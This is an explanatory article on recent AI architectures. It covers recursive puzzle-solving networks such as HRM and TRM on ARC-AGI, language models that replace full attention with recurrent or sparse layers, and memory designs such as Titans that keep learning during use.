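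Each round applies a four-layer module six times, for 24 layers of computation. The maximum of 16 rounds gives 384 layers of computation, but the network has only eight layers of parameters. Training compares the grid with the correct answer after every round, so the network learns both to produce a first answer and to improve a partly wrong one.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced as a simplification of HRM, has a single network of two layers. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives its update rules, which in simpler notation are

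z ← f(z, y + x)

y ← f(y, z)

Here f is the network, x is the puzzle, y is the current answer and z is the intermediate working. With the ARC-AGI settings listed in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), TRM applies the first rule four times and the second once. It repeats this cycle three times per round, which makes 30 layers of computation per round and 480 over 16 rounds.

TRM is also trained differently from HRM. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that HRM's training traces the error back only through the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as fixed. TRM's training traces the error back through the whole last cycle. It also uses a running average of the model's parameters, which reduces overfitting.

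Neither network had any pre-training on text. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports that HRM learned from 960 tasks: 400 public training tasks, 160 from a similar benchmark, and the 400 tasks on which Sapient then evaluated the network. For those last 400, HRM trained on the example pairs but not on the answers to the test inputs. Sapient also made up to 1,000 variants of each task by rotating or flipping the grids or swapping colours. Reports that HRM needed only 1,000 examples therefore leave out up to 960,000 task variants.

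To choose its final answer, HRM also solves many rotated and colour-swapped versions of the same task. The software then reverses those changes in each answer and takes a majority vote.

| Network | Test tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27 million parameters | Public | 41% | – |
| HRM | Hidden | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, 7 million parameters | Public | 45% | 8% |

The hidden tasks are not online, so nobody can tune a system to them. ARC Prize considered HRM's drop from 41% to 32% larger than usual but far too small to suggest that HRM had merely overfitted the public tasks. It did not regard HRM's 2% on ARC-AGI-2 as meaningful progress. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that TRM scored higher than most language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

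### Taking HRM apart

Sapient attributed HRM's success to its two levels, which it compared to slow and fast processing in the brain. ARC Prize tested this by changing one part of HRM at a time and retraining it.

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary transformer of the same size instead of two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two rounds instead of one | 13 points higher |
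| Eight rounds instead of one | Twice as high |
| Training only on the 400 evaluation tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 variants of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost unchanged |
| 30 variants instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the maximum |

HRM's two-level hierarchy therefore contributed little. The ordinary transformer came close to HRM without any tuning, and HRM's extra compute could explain part of the remaining gap. But both models ran in repeated rounds, so the comparison is not evidence against repetition, which had a large effect.

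Repeated rounds improved HRM's scores mostly through their effect on training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one round. Further rounds when answering added less. HRM's rounds therefore differ from a chain of thought, which helps by giving a trained model more computation for each answer.

ARC Prize also found that HRM can't attempt any task that was missing from its training data. When HRM answers a task, it receives the new input and an identification code, but not the example pairs. It learns a vector for each code during training, and needs that vector to select the right rule. HRM therefore has to store each rule in its parameters before it can answer, whereas a language model can infer the rule from the examples without changing its parameters.

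HRM scored 31% without training on the other 560 tasks, so it also learned most of what it needed from the evaluation tasks. ARC Prize compares this to an earlier system by Liao and Gu that trained on each puzzle separately and scored 21%. ARC Prize suspects that HRM would do about as well if trained that way, but did not test this.

The same questions apply to TRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) says the original results left unclear how much came from the architecture, from extra computation when answering, or from task-specific knowledge. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the independent researcher Mithil Vakde, suggests that the architecture is not essential. It describes a small transformer that writes its output grid one token at a time, like a language model. Like HRM, the model learns a vector for each puzzle and trains on the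 example pairs of the evaluation tasks. It equalled TRM on the public tasks after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card, and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Simpler loops and fewer parameters

Later work on recursive networks also gives little support to the hierarchy. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 77.6% when TRM was given more levels of internal state. The same paper discusses the Simple Recursive Model, which has only one state. Its designers suspected that TRM's separate answer state helped mainly by keeping earlier results available, so they instead added a summary of the round's starting point to every update.

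Other designs change the state the loop ends in. Equilibrium Reasoners, for example, are trained so that the state settles at a point that represents the solution, and repeating the loop further doesn't change it.

The model in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* has only 2 million parameters. Its architecture treats symbols as interchangeable, so swapping two colours in a puzzle swaps them in the answer. HRM and TRM have to learn this from recoloured copies of puzzles, much as some molecular models learn rotational symmetry from rotated copies of molecules.

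BDH-CQ, a more distantly related model from the company Pathway, appeared in August 2026. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Pathway's researchers see it as the start of a "post-transformer" era. BDH-CQ also reasons by repeatedly updating internal vectors, but it takes in a task's examples through a recurrent memory when it answers, so it doesn't need the identification codes that HRM depends on. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that the model solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for $0.0007 each. The price is impressive, but the score is below those of HRM and TRM.

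### General language models catch up

The comparison with language models has reversed since 2025. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives verified results from July 2026 for a relatively cheap general model. The table compares these results with HRM's results on hidden tasks.

| | HRM | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 32% | 89.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 cost per task | $1.48 | $0.02 |
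| ARC-AGI-2 score | 2% | 61.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 cost per task | $1.68 | $0.04 |

The costs are not quite comparable, because HRM's include all of its training, while DeepSeek's exclude its far more expensive pre-training. Someone who only wants the puzzles solved will still prefer DeepSeek. Even BDH-CQ, which costs about 1/29 as much as DeepSeek per ARC-AGI-1 task, solves only a third as many tasks, though its score is from the public tasks.

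Larger systems have scored higher on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private tasks and that three other teams passed 85%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses a compressed version of an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component inspects the solutions and revises the answers. This system also refines its answers repeatedly, but it does so in code outside the network. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

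GPT-6 Astra is among the models whose ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the surrounding software. The standard version of this software carries forward only the notes a model saves, while versions adapted to each developer's models also preserve the models' hidden reasoning. The scores for the newest models come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
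| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Running the whole test on GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 with the standard software and $19,000 with the adapted version. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that changing the software can raise a model's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories.

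### Does this refute Chollet?

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many actions a player needs, which is close to the experience in Chollet's formula. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level. With the adapted software, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI, but they now accept that Astra has passed human parity by this measure.

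That is strong evidence against the idea that scaled-up language models can only repeat what they have memorised. It doesn't settle the matter on Chollet's own terms, because the number of actions covers only what happens within a game. Before its first move, a language model has learned from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. If that text counts as experience, the model has still used a huge amount of it. But people also start with knowledge, from evolution and childhood, and nobody knows how to measure the two on one scale. For someone who wants a system that learns new tasks quickly, the number of actions matters more than how the system came to learn quickly.

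ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test the creation of new ideas and should appear in early 2027.

### What a puzzle solver can show

HRM and TRM are much weaker evidence about general intelligence than their scores first suggested. They can't read or hold a conversation, and HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. The best argument for them is that they learn a great deal from little data. Vakde considers learning from little data the most important problem in AI and uses ARC-AGI to study it for that reason. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch has since reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, so small models can still improve a good deal.

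But some of that efficiency comes from the designers. They knew that rotating a grid or swapping its colours usually leaves the puzzle's rule intact, and they used this to turn each task into hundreds. In Chollet's formula, this counts as built-in knowledge. Few such transformations exist for a legal argument or a business plan, so the method may not carry over.

Hand-built knowledge can solve some of these puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's solver, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with TRM's 8%, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger see this as evidence that symbolic reasoning can show some fluid intelligence. The result is also a reason not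 to infer much about a network's generality from a modest ARC-AGI score.

These networks also don't make a strong case for abandoning the transformer. HRM's modules are transformers, and ARC Prize notes that HRM's outer loop and stopping rule resemble those of the Universal Transformer. TRM departs slightly further, because its two layers can replace attention with an MLP-mixer, which combines information across the grid using fixed learned weights. Looping changes how layers connect, but developers can add it to an existing transformer, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra.

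The size of the benefit may also depend on the task. Eight rounds doubled HRM's score, while the strictest comparison of looped language models found only a modest saving in training compute. However, these results measure different things, and part of HRM's gain came from a training method that corrected the model after each attempt, not from the loop.

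## Language models that replace most of their attention

Attention needs little computation and memory on a small puzzle grid, but a coding agent may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that length attention takes up a large part of both. Many developers of large language models therefore now use full attention in only a minority of layers, and some have dropped it altogether.

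### The key-value cache

Full attention uses a lot of computing resources, both when a model reads and when it writes. While reading its input, the model compares every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. While writing, it compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values. The model stores these keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one.

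Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large the cache can become. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 93 layers that combine information across tokens. According to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, each full-attention layer in K3 stores about 1.125 KB per token on each chip. If all 93 layers used full attention, a text of a million tokens would need

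1.125 KB × 93 × 1,000,000 ≈ 105 GB

K3 replaces 69 of these layers with recurrent ones. The other 24 need a 27 GB cache, a reduction of 74%. The recurrent layers add a state of about 54 MB, regardless of the text's length. This state is smaller than the cache they replace for texts longer than about 700 tokens.

K3's full-attention layers already save memory by using multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that compresses the keys and values of all the attention heads into one short vector and stores only that. Without this compression, each layer's cache would be more than 40 times as large.

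### A memory of fixed size

Most of the replacement layers use linear attention. In full attention, the weight on an earlier token depends on e raised to the power of q·k, the product of the current query and that token's key. The model can't calculate this until it has the query, so it must keep every key. Linear attention in its simplest form uses q·k itself as the weight. The output is then

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

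The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query, so the model can add it up while reading and discard the individual keys and values. The sum is a matrix, S, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) identifies interference between entries in this memory as the central weakness of the simple version. Suppose each value is a single number and each key is a pair of numbers. The model stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), so the memory is (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. The model then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys. The memory becomes (11, 15), and the query (1, 0) now returns 11 instead of 5.

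The delta rule reduces the damage by writing only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for the new key. The key (0.6, 0.8) already returns 8.6 and should return 10, so the layer adds only 1.4 times the key, and the memory becomes (5.84, 8.12). The new key then returns exactly 10, and the old one returns 5.84 instead of 5. The same rule lets the layer replace an outdated value instead of adding the new value to it.

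Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, also has a forget gate, α:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

A value of α below 1 shrinks the whole memory a little at each token, which makes room for new information. β sets how much of the correction the layer writes. In the example, both were 1. Kimi's version, Kimi Delta Attention, has a separate α for each entry of the key, so it can forget some kinds of information faster than others.

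No update rule can remove the limit set by the memory's size, though. If each key has d entries, the memory can return at most d unrelated values exactly. In the Kimi Linear model, d is 128 for each attention head, but a long document may contain thousands of names and numbers. Hybrid models therefore keep some full-attention layers for exact recall.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested recall by having tiny two-layer models repeat a random sequence backwards or look up values by their keys. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate of the recurrent layers on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which can forget but has no delta rule, failed both tasks.

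### Hybrids against full attention

Qwen3-Next has 48 layers in groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. As Raschka describes, Qwen3.5 uses the same pattern, and Kimi Linear uses a similar one, with 20 recurrent layers and 7 full-attention layers.

To measure the effect on quality, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active per token. One used full attention throughout, another was a hybrid with Qwen's kind of recurrent layer, and the third was Kimi Linear. All three used the same training recipe and 1.4 trillion tokens of data. The table gives some of the scores reported in *Kimi Linear*, including an average over its 14 tests of the models before fine-tuning.

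| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 short tests | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science), after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| Average of 8 long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The hybrid with Qwen's kind of layer was slightly better than full attention on short texts and slightly worse on long ones, where exact recall matters more. Kimi Linear was better than full attention on both. It also improved faster than the full-attention model when both were trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

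Kimi Linear's long-text result depends partly on leaving position codes out of its full-attention layers, which it can do because the recurrent layers already track the order of the tokens. A version with the usual rotary codes averaged 51.8 on long texts, slightly below full attention. Kimi Linear itself scored below full attention on three of the eight long-text tests: LongBench v2 (35.0 against 36.1), Frames (58.8 against 60.5) and one of the two parts of Long Code Arena (32.7 against 33.2). LongBench v2 and Frames require reasoning across long material, and Frames questions require combining facts from several documents.

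The proportion of full-attention layers also matters. In smaller models with full attention in every layer, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.77. It improved slightly to 5.65 when only one layer in four used full attention, but worsened to 5.82 when only one in sixteen did.

The gain in speed is much larger than the gain in quality, but only on long texts. At a million tokens, Kimi Linear produced up to six times as many tokens per second as the full-attention model, partly because its smaller cache allowed the chips to process more requests at once. It also processed the input 2.9 times faster. Between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, the two models were about equally fast.

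These results come from the design's inventors and cover one model size, and small differences between single training runs may be noise. But the comparison isolates the architecture far better than comparing finished products would. Ling 2.5, for example, has seven recurrent layers for each attention layer, and its developers report that it runs 3.5 times as fast as the older Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens. Raschka points out that the models also differ in other parts of their design and in how many parameters are active, so we can't tell from the figure how much the recurrent layers contributed.

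### Why MiniMax went back

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried a hybrid earlier and gave it up. Its M1 model combined a few full-attention layers with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule. Its next model, M2, used full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The main reason was quality. On benchmarks common at the time, such as MMLU and MATH, the hybrid looked as good as full attention, and MiniMax's small models seemed to confirm this. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to find one fact to know which to look for next. For example, to work out from a set of files who approved a payment, a model may have to find the invoice number, then the contract it belongs to, then the manager responsible for that contract.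 A model that loses any one of these details can't work out the answer, though it may still answer a question that needs only one of them.

MiniMax then designed small tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But Sun did not know whether those tests would predict performance in even larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses nobody had looked for. Finding out would have required large experiments, even though the hybrid was designed to save compute.

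Linear attention also had practical problems. It is more sensitive to rounding errors, and M1 had serious trouble with numerical precision during reinforcement learning. Reusing earlier work is also harder. Many requests to a chatbot or agent begin with text the model has already processed, and a server saves a lot of work by reusing the stored result. With full attention, that result is a key-value cache, which the server can cut off at any token. Linear attention instead stores a recurrent state that mixes together everything the model has read, so the server has to save copies of it at suitable points. Sun estimates that linear attention in theory becomes more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but its software was less mature and fell well short of that.

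MiniMax also tried converting a partly trained full-attention model so that many of its attention heads attended only to a window of recent tokens. Performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun's explanation is that the heads that look up earlier tokens form early in pre-training and hardly change with later training. If so, the result is evidence against converting a model late, but not against training a hybrid from the start.

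Sun gives no scores for the multi-hop weakness, so its size is unknown. M1's recurrent layers also lacked the delta rule, which made a large difference to recall in Zhang and colleagues' small tests. MiniMax's experience is therefore stronger evidence that standard benchmarks can miss a loss of ability than that all hybrids lose ability. Kimi Linear scored 1.7 points lower on Frames, which suggests that newer hybrids may lose some ability too, though the gap is small.

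The software problems have proved solvable. Moonshot AI (Kimi, 2026) reports that its servers reuse stored computation for more than 90% of the input in coding tasks, even though most layers in its K3 model are recurrent.

### Selecting tokens instead of summarising them

MiniMax also soon moved away from full attention. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's M3 series would use sparse attention, in which the model keeps a separate entry for each earlier token but uses only some of those entries at each step.

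In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small learned indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and the main attention uses only the tokens with the highest scores, for instance the top 2,048, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. A token skipped at one step can still be selected at the next, whereas a recurrent state can't recover a detail it has lost. However, the cache stays as large as with full attention, and the indexer must still score every earlier token, although scoring a token takes far less computation than attending to it.

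DeepSeek's V4 models also shrink the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. According to the consultancy Digital Applied, V4 Pro uses about 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache, at a context length of a million tokens.

Sparse attention keeps the transformer's queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers. In Stoll and colleagues' formula for graph transformers, it is equivalent to setting the adjustment B to minus infinity for every token that the indexer excludes. The result is message passing on a graph whose links the model computes anew for each token.

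### Mixture of experts

Developers have reduced the computation in the feed-forward layers too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many separate small networks, called experts. A router scores each expert for the current token, sends the token through the few highest-scoring experts, and adds up their outputs. K3 effectively uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion at a time, so a token needs about a twenty-seventh of the computation it would need if every parameter were used.

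The chips still have to hold all the parameters, and Kimi recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips. Training is also harder, because a router may send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold them stand idle. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes K3's remedy, which uses the range of scores each expert receives to calculate how far to raise or lower those scores so that every expert gets a similar share of tokens.

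Mixture-of-experts layers let a model store more information without doing more computation per token, so the model is more capable for the same compute. But they do not change how tokens exchange information, and each expert is an ordinary feed-forward network.

### The strongest open models of late 2026

The best open-weight model is now a hybrid, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists it at 337 points on an index of general ability on 3 December, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best proprietary model. A proprietary model had first reached K3.1 Pro's level about three months earlier.

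Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers but replaces its 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. No full-attention layers remain, although the sparse layers can still select every token in a text of up to 2,048 tokens.

Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the index, named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 the leaders among open models whose parameters were available by October. The table shows how these and other recent models handle attention, based mostly on SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*.

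| Model | Attention | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 recurrent layers, 24 sparse | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Sparse, with a compressed cache | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Sparse | 744 billion | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sparse, with a compressed cache | 552 billion, plus a separate memory | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing |
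| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Sparse in all 60 layers | 428 billion | 23 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Recurrent and sparse | 176 billion | 6 billion |

All six are mixture-of-experts models with sparse attention. Only Kimi and Qwen also use recurrent layers. So the field largely agrees on avoiding full attention over long texts, but not on the best way to do it.

K3.1 Pro's lead is weak evidence about which way is better. The model is much larger than the others, with about twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In its post on K3.1 Pro, Kimi attributes the improvement over K3 to far more post-training. The company also reports that K3 converts training compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure combines the effects of the recurrent layers, new connections between distant layers, more experts, and better data and training.

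K3.1 Pro shows that a model can perform very well on difficult work without full attention. By Kimi's figures, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a far harder test than the benchmarks that misled MiniMax. Nobody has trained a version of K3.1 Pro with full attention, so it is unknown whether one would have done even better.

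### When lower cost becomes ability

Sun thinks no one would bother with linear or sparse attention if compute were unlimited, and calls the whole effort a race to save compute. This seems right for sparse attention, which approximates full attention and can normally match it at best. Recurrent layers are a partial exception. Some can track a changing state in a way that attention can't, and Kimi Linear beat full attention when trained on the same number of tokens. But its average lead was only about 2 points, so most of the benefit still comes from saving compute.

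Compute and memory are limited in practice, so a large enough saving can decide whether a model can do a task at all. Suppose a server has 30 GB per chip for the cache of one request. That holds about 1.1 million tokens with K3's layout, but would hold only about 290,000 with full attention in all 93 layers. An agent whose task produces 600,000 tokens of code, error messages and notes could keep the whole record with K3's layout, but would have to throw away or summarise about half of it with full attention.

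Cheaper tokens also help in reinforcement learning, where generating a model's many attempts at long tasks takes much of the compute. A model that generates tokens several times faster can make more attempts for the same money. This benefit depends on length too, because Kimi Linear's design would give almost no speedup on attempts of 10,000 tokens but could give a large one on attempts of several hundred thousand.

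However, keeping a longer history is not always better than summarizing it well. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2% when the software condensed its history after 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when it kept everything in its million-token window. Keeping the full history brought no visible gain in this kind of search, probably because most of the pages an agent reads turn out to be irrelevant. A large software project would be a better test of the longer window, because any early detail may matter later.

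Replacing three quarters of the attention layers also lets a model keep only about four times as much text in the same memory. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second for a week would produce about 30 million tokens, and K3's 24 full-attention layers would need roughly 800 GB of cache on each chip to keep them all. Sparse attention doesn't remove this problem unless it also compresses the cache. A model with only recurrent layers could run for a year with the same 54 MB state, but it would have lost most of the details from the first day.

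## Models that keep learning during use

An agent that can look back over a million tokens still has the same parameters at the end of a task as at the start. What it worked out is lost unless software stores it as text or the developer uses it to train a later model. A person, by contrast, gets better at a job after doing it for six months. Some critics of language models see this difference as a major obstacle to general intelligence. Several groups have designed networks that change some of their own parameters while they run.

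### The saxophone student

Patel set out the objection in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks should have suited the models well, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He complained mainly that the models, unlike his human editors, never got better with practice.

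Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Better notes would not help much, because nobody learns an instrument from written instructions alone.

The models did learn within a session, but each new session started from nothing. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it made good suggestions after seeing how he rewrote them. Software can summarise a session to save space, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, often undid an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

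Patel thought there was an even chance that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and an even chance that it could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a human by 2032. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that developers were spending money on reinforcement learning to build particular skills into models in advance, which would make little sense if they were close to a model that learned as people do.

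### A memory trained while it reads

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a Google Research paper, proposes one of the best-known designs of this kind. A Titans model uses ordinary attention for a limited stretch of recent text and a small network as a memory of everything earlier. The model trains this memory as it reads, with the same basic method that developers use to train a whole model.

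The model turns each token into a key, k, and a value, v, much as attention does. The memory should return v when it receives k, so its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, gives the change in the error for a small change in each of the memory's parameters. A large gradient means that the token was unexpected, and Behrouz and colleagues call it the token's surprise. The update is

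Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ sets how strongly the new token affects the model's memory, η sets how much of the previous step the model repeats, and α sets how much of the old memory it erases.

Suppose the memory is a single number, 2, which it multiplies by the key. A token arrives with key 1 and value 5. The memory returns 2, so the error is (2 − 5)² = 9 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) × 1 = −6. Let θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.05, and let the previous step be 0.4. The new step is then

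0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.8

and the memory becomes 0.95 × 2 + 0.8 = 2.7. It now returns 2.7 for this key, which is closer to 5, and the error falls from 9 to about 5.3.

If the next token has key 1 and value 2.7, the memory already returns the right value and the gradient is zero. The model still repeats half of the previous step, so the memory moves to 0.95 × 2.7 + 0.4 ≈ 2.97. Behrouz and colleagues included this carry-over because what follows a surprising event is often worth remembering even if it isn't surprising itself. In this example, though, the carry-over strengthens the memory of the first token and makes the memory of the second slightly worse. The model recalculates η, θ and α for each token, so it can learn to switch the carry-over off when the subject changes.

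This update is almost the same as the one in the recurrent layers of Qwen and Kimi if the carry-over is removed and the memory is a single matrix. Titans is therefore closely related to designs that developers already use at scale. Its additions seem to help. In a test on long texts, the memory scored 92.7% with several layers and the carry-over. The score fell to 85.3% with only one layer, and to 87.1% without the carry-over.

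### How well Titans works

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million parameters. The table shows results for the largest size, after training on 30 billion tokens. Of the three combined versions of Titans, one feeds the memory's output into attention as extra context, one blends it with attention's output through a gate, and one places the memory in a layer before attention.

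| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Average of 8 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.2 | 48.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.9 | 51.4 |
| Titans, memory only | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| Titans, extra context | 19.9 | 52.5 |
| Titans, gate | 18.6 | 52.5 |
| Titans, separate layer | 19.1 | 50.9 |

The best versions of Titans beat the transformer by 3.9 points, but an existing hybrid already beat it by 2.8. The paper states that all three combined versions beat the existing hybrids, but at this size the last one's average score doesn't beat them all.

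Titans did much better at finding a fact hidden in a long text. In the hardest of three such tests, with 16,000 tokens, the memory-only version scored 80.6% and the extra-context version 95.2%. Three purely recurrent rivals (DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and an earlier design that also trains its memory while reading) all scored zero. But the comparison didn't include a transformer with full attention, the natural choice for exact recall.

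Behrouz and colleagues also fine-tuned a Titans model for a benchmark of questions about facts scattered through very long documents. They report that it outperformed Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters, even though Llama had the help of retrieval, in which software searched the documents and gave it relevant passages. The result is good evidence that such a memory can hold useful information from long texts, but not that the model would be better at other work.

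The original paper came without code. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025), from Sapienza University of Rome, rebuilt the design and tested it on small problems. On film recommendation, adding the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but a standard transformer scored 0.45. The rebuilt model had to read its input in short chunks, which hurt its performance, and the memory mostly made up for the loss.

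In their most relevant experiment, they tested learning after training by freezing the rest of the model and letting only the memory keep learning from new news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy at filling in missing words had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. One possible reason is that the frozen layers couldn't use what the memory had learned. The experiment is too small to show that the idea fails, since even the best version filled in only about 6% of the missing words correctly. But it suggests that a memory can keep changing without improving the model's performance.

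Titans also leaves Patel's main problem unsolved. Its memory normally starts afresh with each new text, so what it learned from one user's essay would be gone in the next session. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related memory design, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "training" for this reason. A developer could save the memory and reload it, but it has a limited size and loses a little of its content with each token, so over months new experience would gradually overwrite the old.

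### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) tries to make models retain what they learn for longer. It compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. A transformer's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its knowledge, stop changing when training ends. Its attention adapts to every new token, but no part of it adapts more slowly, over hours or weeks.

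To fix this, they replace each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million. Each block adds up the gradients from all the tokens since its last update, then changes its parameters in one step. The blocks stay fixed between updates, so the computer can process many tokens in parallel.

This should also reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions of the design, the slower blocks help set the fast blocks' starting values, so the fast blocks can recover what was overwritten.

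Behrouz and colleagues used this idea to build Hope, a model that combines these blocks with an extended form of Titans. In ordinary attention, the tables that turn tokens into keys and values are fixed after training. Hope replaces them with small memories that keep changing as the model reads, and the parts that set how fast it learns and forgets change too. A simpler version keeps standard attention and redesigns only the feed-forward layers.

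To test continual learning, the researchers made the feed-forward layers of two Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, adaptable and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn new categories over time without forgetting earlier ones. The three datasets contained 150 kinds of customer request, 77 kinds of banking question and 70 Wikipedia topics. The Hope models were the most accurate on all three. They beat methods designed to prevent forgetting, as well as Llama models that had the same additional training but learned the categories only from examples in the prompt.

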